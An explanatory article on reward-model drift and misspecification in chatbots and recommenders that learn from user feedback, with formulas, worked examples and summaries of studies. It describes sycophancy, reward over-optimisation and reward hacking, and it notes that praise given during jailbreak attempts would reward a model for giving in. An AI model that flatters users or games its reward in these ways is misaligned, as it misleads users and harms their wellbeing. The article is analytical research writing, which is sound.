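# Reward-model drift and misspecification in systems that learn from user feedback

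## What is a system that learns from user feedback, and how can its reward go wrong?

A system that learns from user feedback is software whose later behaviour depends on how people reacted to its earlier behaviour. Chatbots, coding assistants and the recommender systems behind news feeds and video sites often work this way. User feedback here means anything users do that the operator turns into a training signal, such as a star rating, an emoji, a follow-up message, an accepted edit or a return visit the next day. A thumbs-down expresses a judgement, whereas clicks, return visits and conversation length only record use and are usually called engagement signals.

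Operators train on feedback because they cannot directly measure the true objective, which is what the designers or users want, such as a correct answer or an evening well spent. They can log users' reactions, so they compute a number from those, called the proxy reward, and train on it instead. The proxy reward usually rises and falls with the true objective, but not always. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data among the likely causes.

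### The feedback loop

Suppose an assistant has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every reply, and a user asks it how to get red wine out of a shirt. The assistant chooses its outputs by a rule called a policy. In a language model, the policy is a set of probabilities over possible replies, and the assistant draws one of them. The user reads the reply and presses thumbs-up, thumbs-down or, most often, nothing.

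The operator then turns reactions into labels, 1 for up and 0 for down, and must also decide how to label replies that get no reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a loop of this kind at Meta, built on the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the company's chatbot. They labeled every reply without a heart 0. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, so they raised the share of examples with hearts to 10% in a training set of a million.

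The operator uses the labels to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people will judge or react to an output. Training a policy involves scoring far more replies than users will ever rate, so the reward model supplies the scores. Han and colleagues built theirs from a small language model by replacing its output layer with one that gives a single number, the probability that a reply gets a heart.

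The training program then has the assistant write several replies to a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The operator compares the new version with the old one on randomly chosen live users (an A/B test) and, if the results look good, deploys it. People react to the new replies, and their reactions become the next batch of labels.

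One pass through the loop can take months or only hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports about five hours for Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. Some loops also have no separate reward model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives an example for Cursor's autocomplete in which a suggestion earns 0.75 points if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so showing one earns more than showing nothing only when p is above 0.25. The reward Cursor uses in practice is more complicated.

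The reward model shapes the policy, and the policy determines which replies people see and can rate, and therefore what the next reward model learns from. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that errors in the reward model can accumulate, and that they are hard to correct through feedback once the policy no longer produces varied alternatives.

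### Two formulas

Many reward models learn from comparisons. Suppose the assistant sometimes shows two replies, a and b, and asks which is better. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Here r(a) is the score of reply a. The formula gives the chance that a person picks a over b, which depends only on the difference between their scores. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when a leads by one point, and 95% when a leads by three. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable.

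*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding ten points to every reply's score changes none of the predictions, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply fits the same formula if b is an imaginary reply with a score fixed at zero. The level of r(a) is then meaningful, and a score above zero means that a thumbs-up is more likely than not. In both versions, r depends on the prompt and the reply but not on who is judging or when, and that omission causes much of the trouble with drift.

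The second formula states what the policy training tries to maximise:

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The expected reward is the average score of the replies the policy produces. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, normally the same model before this round of training. It is the average, over replies sampled from the new policy, of the logarithm of each reply's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference. A reply that has become ten times as likely adds a penalty of about 2.3β. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, and when β is small, the score almost entirely determines how the policy changes.

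*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of this recipe to language models, gives several reasons for the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. In the paper's style tasks, people were asked to judge only the style, so the penalty also served to keep the text coherent and on topic. But it measures only how far the policy has moved from the original model, so a short compliment at the start of each reply may increase it very little.

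### Choosing an item and composing a reply

Recommender systems used such loops long before chatbots did, and Han and colleagues cite them as the model for their own method. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the common design. Moderators remove items that break the rules from a pool of existing items, which sometimes number in the billions. A fast program then narrows the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower program scores each candidate, mostly by the predicted probability that the user will click, share, watch or otherwise respond. The highest-scoring candidates fill the feed, often after a final reordering for variety.

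Both kinds of system predict reactions, use those predictions to select outputs, and learn from what happens next. A recommender picks from existing items, which other users have often already reacted to. A language model instead writes new text. It gives every possible string some probability, however small, and training can make a kind of reply common even if nobody had written or rated one like it before. This gives a reward model far more ways to be wrong. The difference between the two kinds of system is shrinking, though. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) covers recommenders that edit existing items or generate new ones.

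### Wrong from the start, or wrong later

Misspecification is a systematic gap between the proxy reward and the true objective. It can exist from the start. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) gives examples from recommenders, where people reply to a post because it made them angry or watch addictive videos out of temptation, and the system counts both as success. In the wine stain example, the user may press thumbs-up because the advice sounded confident, then find out after the wash that it was bad. A reward model that predicts this thumbs-up perfectly still rewards bad advice, and more feedback of the same kind would not help.

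Reward-model drift is a growing gap between the reward model's scores and people's judgements, caused by changes in the policy, the users or the data since the model was fitted. The two can agree closely at first. Han and colleagues checked their reward model against ten past versions of the chatbot and found a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the change in the rate of hearts from live users. But none of those versions had trained directly on hearts, so the figure describes the reward model before any policy had been optimised against it.

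Drift and misspecification are separate faults, but they can occur together. If the policy, the users and the way they use the feedback buttons all stopped changing, drift would stop but the existing misspecification would remain unchanged.

### Where drift comes from

**The policy moves.** Suppose a few of the rated replies opened with a friendly remark, and users liked it. The reward model gives friendliness a high score, so training increases it until the assistant opens with a paragraph of praise. No user has rated such a reply, so its score is an extrapolation. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the general mechanism, in which optimisation itself moves the policy away from the outputs on which the reward model was fitted. If training continues, the score can keep rising while quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

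More labels on the old replies do not necessarily cure this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show why. A reward model generally cannot reproduce human judgement exactly, so fitting it means finding the best compromise for the replies in the data. The best compromise for last month's replies is generally not the best one for today's, even with unlimited data about last month's. (They call this a shift "under model misspecification", a narrower use of the word: no setting of the reward model's parameters matches people's judgements.)

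The direct remedy is to collect on-policy data, meaning data from the current version of the system. Ziegler and colleagues tried this by collecting new human comparisons during training and refitting the reward model 19 times. On summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the resulting policy to one trained on old comparisons 71% of the time. On the simpler style tasks it made no clear difference, so how much this drift matters depends on the task. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) made this a standing procedure, to be repeated "indefinitely", with new comparisons, a new reward model and a new policy in each round.

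**The users change.** Someone learning to program may want every line explained, and a year later want only the code. This is called preference shift, and it can happen without the assistant causing it. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) studied it in more than 100 million film ratings by Netflix customers. Allowing for change over time made predictions clearly more accurate, but they were most accurate when old ratings kept their full weight, because much of people's old taste persists.

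A preference shift is induced when the system itself causes it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a user, Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly but quite content. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical in which a recommender's short, fast videos reduce the viewer's patience for anything long. Collecting fresh labels works well enough for the programmer, whose new ratings express a new need, but Alice would keep giving the assistant a thumbs-up. Standard training methods assume one fixed set of preferences, so they have no rule for deciding whether her earlier or later preferences should count.

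**The signal changes its meaning.** Users of Meta's chatbot often gave a heart to end a conversation. In the training data of Han and colleagues, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, and the policy they trained most heavily on hearts said goodbye too often. At first this is misspecification, since some of the hearts never meant "good answer". It can become drift when new feedback is collected from the trained chatbot. A chatbot that says goodbye more often will probably get more farewell hearts, which would make a heart in the new data weaker evidence of a good answer than one in the old data.

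Star ratings can shift too. In early 2004 the average Netflix rating jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Koren ruled out an influx of less demanding customers, because people who had been rating films since before 2003 showed the same jump. Part of the rise came from a better match between viewers and films, which kept improving from then on. The rest was a one-time increase across all films and viewers. Koren guessed that Netflix had reworded the labels beside the stars, so that five stars went from something like "superb movie" to "loved it", but the ratings alone could not confirm this.

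## What do users' reactions measure, and what do they miss?

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply enough to press a button, but the operator wants to know whether the reply was good for that user. How well a thumbs-up indicates this depends on who gives it, when they give it, and what they know at the time.

### Who reacts, and to what

Most people never react. At Meta, about one chatbot message in a thousand gets a heart, so the label 0 covers replies that users disliked, liked without reacting to, or never finished reading. Han and colleagues found that, apart from farewells, hearts appeared mostly where people bonded with the chatbot, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing. A reward model fitted to hearts therefore learns much more about warmth and farewells than about the kinds of help that users rarely think to reward with a heart.

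People who react may also differ from people who do not. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They warn that because users chose which conversations to rate, the sample differs from ordinary traffic and may contain more problematic cases. The mix of rated conversations can also change. If a better model makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will complain about them, and other kinds of conversation will make up a larger share of the ratings even if they have not become more common.

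Asking every user for a rating could make them less satisfied. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites earlier evidence that frequent requests for feedback can have this effect. It proposes using traces that people leave anyway, such as where they point the mouse while reading.

Follow-up messages are also plentiful. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, marked the feedback by hand in 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat's users got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their logs, while LMSYS's users mostly came to compare models. The researchers counted rephrased requests and messages such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback. In WildChat, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onwards contained feedback. Very little of it was praise, perhaps because users may get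 a better answer by complaining but usually gain nothing from praising.

An operator would have to find these messages automatically, which proved difficult. With an improved prompt, the language model GPT-4o-mini identified only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

### What a reward model picks up

Meta's reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users seldom give a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues tried using a small safety classifier to remove such examples from the training data, but this helped only slightly. They kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

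When silence counts as 0, a refusal that users accept without comment gets the same score as a bad answer. In the logs that Liu and colleagues studied, refusals made up less than 3% of replies, and they were about as common among replies that drew complaints as among all replies. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to break its rules, and users praised it to encourage it to continue. Training on that praise would reward the model for giving in.

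Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, even though users gave hearts to factual answers they believed to be correct. The model was still good at its actual task, scoring a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe four further biases. They worked on AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and trained models to predict several user reactions, including a thumbs-up, a heart, and another message within ten minutes.

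The first problem is delayed feedback. Suppose someone asks for a birthday poem, and the assistant asks who it is for, then writes a good one. The user gives the poem a thumbs-up but doesn't rate the question, although it made the poem better. A model trained on these labels learns to prefer long answers to clarifying questions.

Ending bias is the same problem as the farewell hearts. Users often press thumbs-up as a conversation closes, so the model learns to associate approval with the thanks and compliments found there. Nie and colleagues connect this bias with the sycophancy, or excessive flattery, of the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

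The third bias arises because the ratio of positive to negative labels depends on what people are doing. If, for example, 90% of ratings are positive in romantic role-play and 60% in image generation, a reward model could predict ratings fairly well by identifying the activity and outputting 0.9 or 0.6, without assessing the quality of the reply at all. This shortcut can distort training even when training compares replies to the same prompt, as it usually does. One reply can sound more romantic than another, and the shortcut would then reward a character for steering the conversation towards romance.

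Finally, earlier turns confound the label. A user who has enjoyed the previous ten messages may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre eleventh, and Nie and colleagues found that their reward models relied too much on the mood of the conversation so far. Han and colleagues tested single labels that were known to concern the final reply. They took a public set of paired comparisons between final replies, kept one reply from each pair, and labeled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if they had not. A reward model trained on these labels ranked replies only about 3% less accurately than one trained on the full pairs. That result may not hold for users who react in the middle of a chat, because their labels may also reflect earlier turns.

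### Why people reward replies that do not serve them

Some errors come from the reactions themselves, and would remain even if every user reacted and the reward model predicted the reactions perfectly. People like to hear that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments, with 1,604 participants, on how this affects ratings. In one, participants read about an invented conflict in which most outside observers thought the person asking for advice was in the wrong, then saw an AI reply that either took that person's side or did not. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that was either affirming or not.

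In both experiments, people rated the affirming replies about 9% higher in quality, roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to use it again. But they became surer that they were in the right, and their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 28% lower in the invented conflicts and 10% lower in the real ones.

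Participants were randomly assigned to a model, so the affirmation caused these differences. But the study measured intentions just after the conversation, so it cannot show how many fewer apologies people later made. In the real conflicts, nobody could check who had been at fault. The important result for a reward model is that the replies that made people less willing to make amends also got higher ratings.

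People may also not notice how a reply has affected them. Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier to find conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users let Claude make moral judgements or important personal decisions for them. All three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall.

The classifier also checked for signs that harm had already occurred. Ratings were again above average when users had adopted a false belief, such as an elaborate conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed. They were far below average when users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written for them. These users had often expressed regret, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". This fits the idea that users give a thumbs-down for harm only once they have recognised it.

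The comparison is limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, and we don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who come for reassurance may simply be easier to please. Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs were also rare, making up less than 0.1% of a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations.

### Does coming back mean that people benefit?

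One way to check a quick reaction is to test whether it predicts a later outcome. Han and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how a yes-or-no outcome varies with other quantities. Their outcome was retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They adjusted for how many prompts people wrote on the first day and how often they generated images.

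A ten-percentage-point rise in a person's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise in the thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 30% of new users normally stayed, 8% higher odds would mean that about 31.6% would stay.

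This regression helped persuade Meta to train on hearts, but it shows only a correlation. Someone who already likes chatbots will probably give more hearts and come back more often, even if the replies influence neither. Retention also doesn't measure welfare. People return to a product out of habit or loneliness, and they may leave because it solved their problem.

A user's early return can mislead even as a measure of engagement. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a classifier at Meta to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours, then checked whether its scores could forecast the results of seven-day A/B tests. In 113 comparisons between a new version of an assistant and the current one, the raw score pointed in the wrong direction 31 times. A calibrated measure built on that score made no such mistakes. But calibration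 only improved the forecast of engagement, and Li and colleagues warn that a badly chosen label yields "a precise score for the wrong construct".

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how people can use a product more while getting less from it. The platform in their model wants only to make users happy, but all it can observe is how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, although the guest was hoping the chips would go away.

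In the model, a person looks at one item after another. Each item takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. While the person is interested, an item is worth v on average, and after each item they stay interested with probability q. Once they lose interest, they get nothing more from the feed and would like to leave. But after each item there is a probability p that they go on to the next one on impulse, before they stop to think.

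Interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. Impulse then adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. So:

average items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Take v = 2 and W = 1. The table compares an original feed with three possible changes.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
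| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

In both the second and third rows, people view nine items on average, so an operator can't distinguish the two changes by average session length, even though one nearly doubles the benefit and the other removes most of it. If p rises above its value in the last row, a visit does more harm than good on average, and a person who can foresee this stops visiting. An operator who kept increasing p would see sessions lengthen steadily and then fall abruptly to zero.

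A strong pull is not always bad, because tempting items can also be better. Suppose v rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 added to p, with everything else as in the original feed. The net gain is then greatest at p = 0.5, where people view six items and gain 6. Sessions are longest at p ≈ 0.9, where people view about 13.6 items but gain nothing. More engagement therefore indicates higher welfare up to p = 0.5 and lower welfare beyond it.

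This is a theory, so it shows what can happen but not how often it does. It also treats the reflective self's judgement as what the person really wants, though someone who enjoys a wasted evening might disagree. Still, the model shows that usage data lack any sign of whether people were glad they stayed. An operator could find out by surveying users, as an audit of Twitter's ranking did.

Users could also try to correct the signal through their own behaviour, but *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) shows why this is hard. A person might want calm music for work, but listen to ten songs once a lively one starts and only five once a calm one starts. Even if they always accept calm music, an algorithm that maximises listening time will choose it only if they reject lively music more than half the time. The longer the lively music would keep them listening,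 the more often they have to reject it.

### The case for learning from users

The usual alternative is to pay annotators to compare replies according to the company's guidelines. Han and colleagues object that this optimises for preferences defined by researchers, while users have their own goals and circumstances. A user who asks how to remove a wine stain can try the advice and report the result, whereas an annotator has no stained shirt to test it on. A programmer who runs the suggested code may also learn something that reading it would not reveal.

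Researchers disagree about whether such knowledge can be recovered from chat logs. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to replace ones that users had criticised, using either the original request alone or the request and the user's complaint. They trained small models on each set. With WildChat data, including the complaint raised one model's score from 6.38 to 6.86 on a test of short questions, but lowered its score from about 28 to 23 on a test of longer and harder ones. They concluded that user feedback is a noisy training signal.

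Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the way researchers score the results. They had a larger and a smaller model revise 1,000 replies from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. The feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the user's complaint from 70% to 89% for the larger model, and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the complaint, an AI judge comparing the two revisions preferred that one just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. An evaluation that relies on such a judge can therefore miss real improvements.

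The figures for real conversations are weaker evidence than they look. They come from a second AI check of whether a revision had addressed the complaint, which clearly favors a model that has read the complaint. That check also agreed only slightly with human reviewers (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

In a companion experiment that gives firmer evidence, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers, for example by shortening a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Here the check agreed well with people (kappa 0.81), and feedback raised the share of repaired answers from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller. But the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback, so the feedback was better informed than a real user's often is. Together the experiments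 are good evidence that specific complaints help a model repair a reply. They provide much less evidence about training on thumbs or hearts alone, which come with no explanation.

Feedback that is right for one user can also be wrong for others. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, the next person with the same request may still want one with cheese. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge whether real feedback should apply to all users who ask the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should. A reward model that receives the prompt and the reply, but no information about the user, would apply the rest to everyone as well.

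Annotators are noisy too. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies for how engaging they were. Training a reward model on these judgements barely improved its agreement with a randomly chosen annotator, which stayed at about 59% to 60%. On pairs where all three agreed, its accuracy rose from 67% to about 71%. Nie and colleagues still made annotators' preferences their main reward, because they could control the quality and composition of that data. But the annotators were also judging engagement, so this control did not bring the measure any closer to users' welfare.

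Guidelines based on something other than engagement may work better than users' reactions, though perhaps only slightly. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to confirm a doubtful belief or take over a personal decision, sampled 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected replies were harmful about as often as those in the whole sample. Selection did not show the clear tilt towards harmful replies that the researchers had found in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it did not reduce the share of harmful replies either.

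## How does training turn a small bias in the reward into a large change in behaviour?

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated affirming replies only slightly higher than others. A policy trained on such ratings can still end up affirming almost everyone, because training keeps raising the probability of higher-scoring replies until the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward. By then the policy may be far more one-sided than the raters were.

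### Solving the KL-penalised objective

The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Write π₀ for the reference policy and π for the trained one, and suppose that π has reached the maximum for some prompt. Moving a sliver of probability from reply a to reply b then brings no improvement. Per unit of probability moved, the expected reward changes by r(b) − r(a), and the penalty changes by β × [log(π(b)/π₀(b)) − log(π(a)/π₀(a))]. The two changes must be equal, since otherwise a move in one direction or the other would help. Therefore:

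π(b)/π(a) = π₀(b)/π₀(a) × exp((r(b) − r(a))/β)

This holds for every pair of replies, so the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β):

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this is the only maximum, and that every reply that starts with a nonzero probability still has one after training.

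Suppose that 30% of an assistant's replies flatter the user, and that raters prefer a flattering reply to a plain one 62% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. If all flattering replies have one score and all plain replies another, training multiplies the odds of flattery, which start at 0.3/0.7, by exp(0.5/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model.

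| β | Odds multiplied by | Flattering replies after training | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 76% | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 98% | 1.11 |

Raters would still choose the plain reply in 38% of comparisons, but with β at 0.1 the assistant almost never writes one. The size of this shift depends only on the reward gap between the two replies divided by β, so doubling all the reward model's scores has the same effect as halving β.

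A real policy is a neural network that can only approximate this solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when β is small, any advantage in reward will eventually outweigh such a policy's closeness to the reference policy, and training will tend to collapse onto a narrow range of replies.

### Which way a trait moves

In practice flattering replies have a range of scores, and some plain replies beat some flattering ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out which way a trait moves in that case. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let g be 1 if a reply agrees with a false belief that the user has expressed, and 0 if it does not. At the optimum:

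change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is taken over replies from the reference policy. It is positive if agreeing replies tend to have larger values of exp(r/β), and agreement then becomes more common. For a yes-or-no trait with an initial share p, the formula becomes:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing replies and m₀ is the average over the rest. In the flattery example, with β = 0.25 and plain replies scored at zero, m₁ is 7.39, m₀ is 1 and Z is 2.92. The change is 0.21 × 6.39/2.92 = 0.46, so the share of agreeing replies rises from 30% to 76%.

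The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when a model nearly always corrects the user, so Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from this amplification. But under hard training (β = 0.1) with the same reward gap, a trait that starts at 1% still reaches 60%.

When training is gentle (β is large), exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so agreement grows if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones and shrinks if they score lower. Harder training (a smaller β) gives more weight to the highest scores, which can reverse the direction. Suppose correcting replies score 0, while 90% of agreeing replies score −0.5 and the other 10% score 1. Agreeing replies are worse on average, and at β = 1 their share falls from 30% to 26%. At β = 0.25 it rises to 71%, because the few high-scoring replies get much more weight. Sycophancy can therefore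 fall in a cautious trial run even when a full run would increase it.

### How rater bias enters the reward

Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can show how raters weigh agreement against correction. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, then average over pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing replies exactly when the average log-odds are positive. If the fit is imperfect, the reward model still learns the bias as long as the bias is large compared with the model's errors.

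This average can be negative even when agreeing replies win most comparisons, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose agreeing replies win 60% of the time against nine-tenths of the corrections, but only 1% of the time against the rest, which are exceptionally clear. Agreeing replies then win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, so gentle training would reduce agreement.

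Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply. Raters tend to prefer a reply that repeats a misconception they hold, and an independent annotator may not hold the user's misconception. They did not test this, but if it is right, thumbs-up data from users should produce more sycophancy than comparisons by independent annotators.

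The researchers used factual questions with known answers. They either added a wrong belief to the question, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the replies that endorsed the error scored higher on average than those that corrected it.

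The researchers then used best-of-n sampling to test whether this gap predicts behaviour. This method draws n replies from an unchanged policy and keeps the highest-scoring one, so a larger n means harder optimisation. Sycophancy rose with n on prompts where endorsements had scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence that the gap predicts the direction of the change. The share of 30% to 40% is less informative about a deployed assistant, because the researchers planted the false beliefs and instructed the model to write each kind of reply.

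The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief. For each prompt, the smallest penalty that keeps the trained policy from agreeing more often than the reference policy is β × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the flattery example, this penalty is 0.5 at every β and exactly cancels the reward gap. The resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced among all policies that meet this limit, so it keeps as much as possible of what the model would have learned.

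The correction needs a program that detects agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. The detector will make mistakes, and a policy trained against it may learn to exploit them, for example by endorsing a claim through selective framing. Calculating a penalty for every prompt also takes too much computation at scale, so in practice one penalty would cover all prompts and prevent an increase only on average. Even a perfect correction would leave flattery at its original 30%. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, though they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

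### The over-optimisation curve

The flattery example has a single error of known size. A real reward model has many errors, and they tend to grow as the policy moves away from the replies that people rated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the combined effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the policy's scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

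The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gold gain = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. A larger a makes the gain faster, and a larger b makes the fall earlier and steeper. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Beyond that point the policy would be worse than before training. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it later predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

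Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true score mainly to patterns that stop holding outside the training data, such as a link between longer answers and better ones. Random noise in the reward model does not explain it. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of true score on average. The policy then improves less than the proxy score suggests, but its true score still rises.

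Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little, though the researchers tried only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

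The experiment treats the gold model's labels as correct, an assumption that can fail with user feedback. If users reward flattery, a gold model that imitates their ratings will also give flattery high scores, and those scores would keep rising while the assistant became worse for its users. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and what people really want as the main limitation of their work.

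Over-optimisation is also different from overfitting. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert explains that an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy earns a higher reward even on new prompts, so held-out prompts don't reveal the problem unless the replies are judged by a measure other than that reward.

Later studies found the same curve in methods that train the policy directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods over-optimise too, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the decline can begin before training has gone through the data once.

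In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using an AI judge that checked replies against a list of criteria. A stronger judge graded the model every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion was always worth exploiting, reduced that fall to about 16 points.

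The original study found no clean rule for the effect of more data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and found that the highest gold gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would then raise the achievable gain by only about 41%. Their theory compares training to picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, where each further draw is less likely to beat the best so far. It also implies that the amount of KL divergence an operator can safely allow grows with log M. For their smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well. They tested only selection and reweighting of sampled replies, not policy training.

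### When the reward leaves something out

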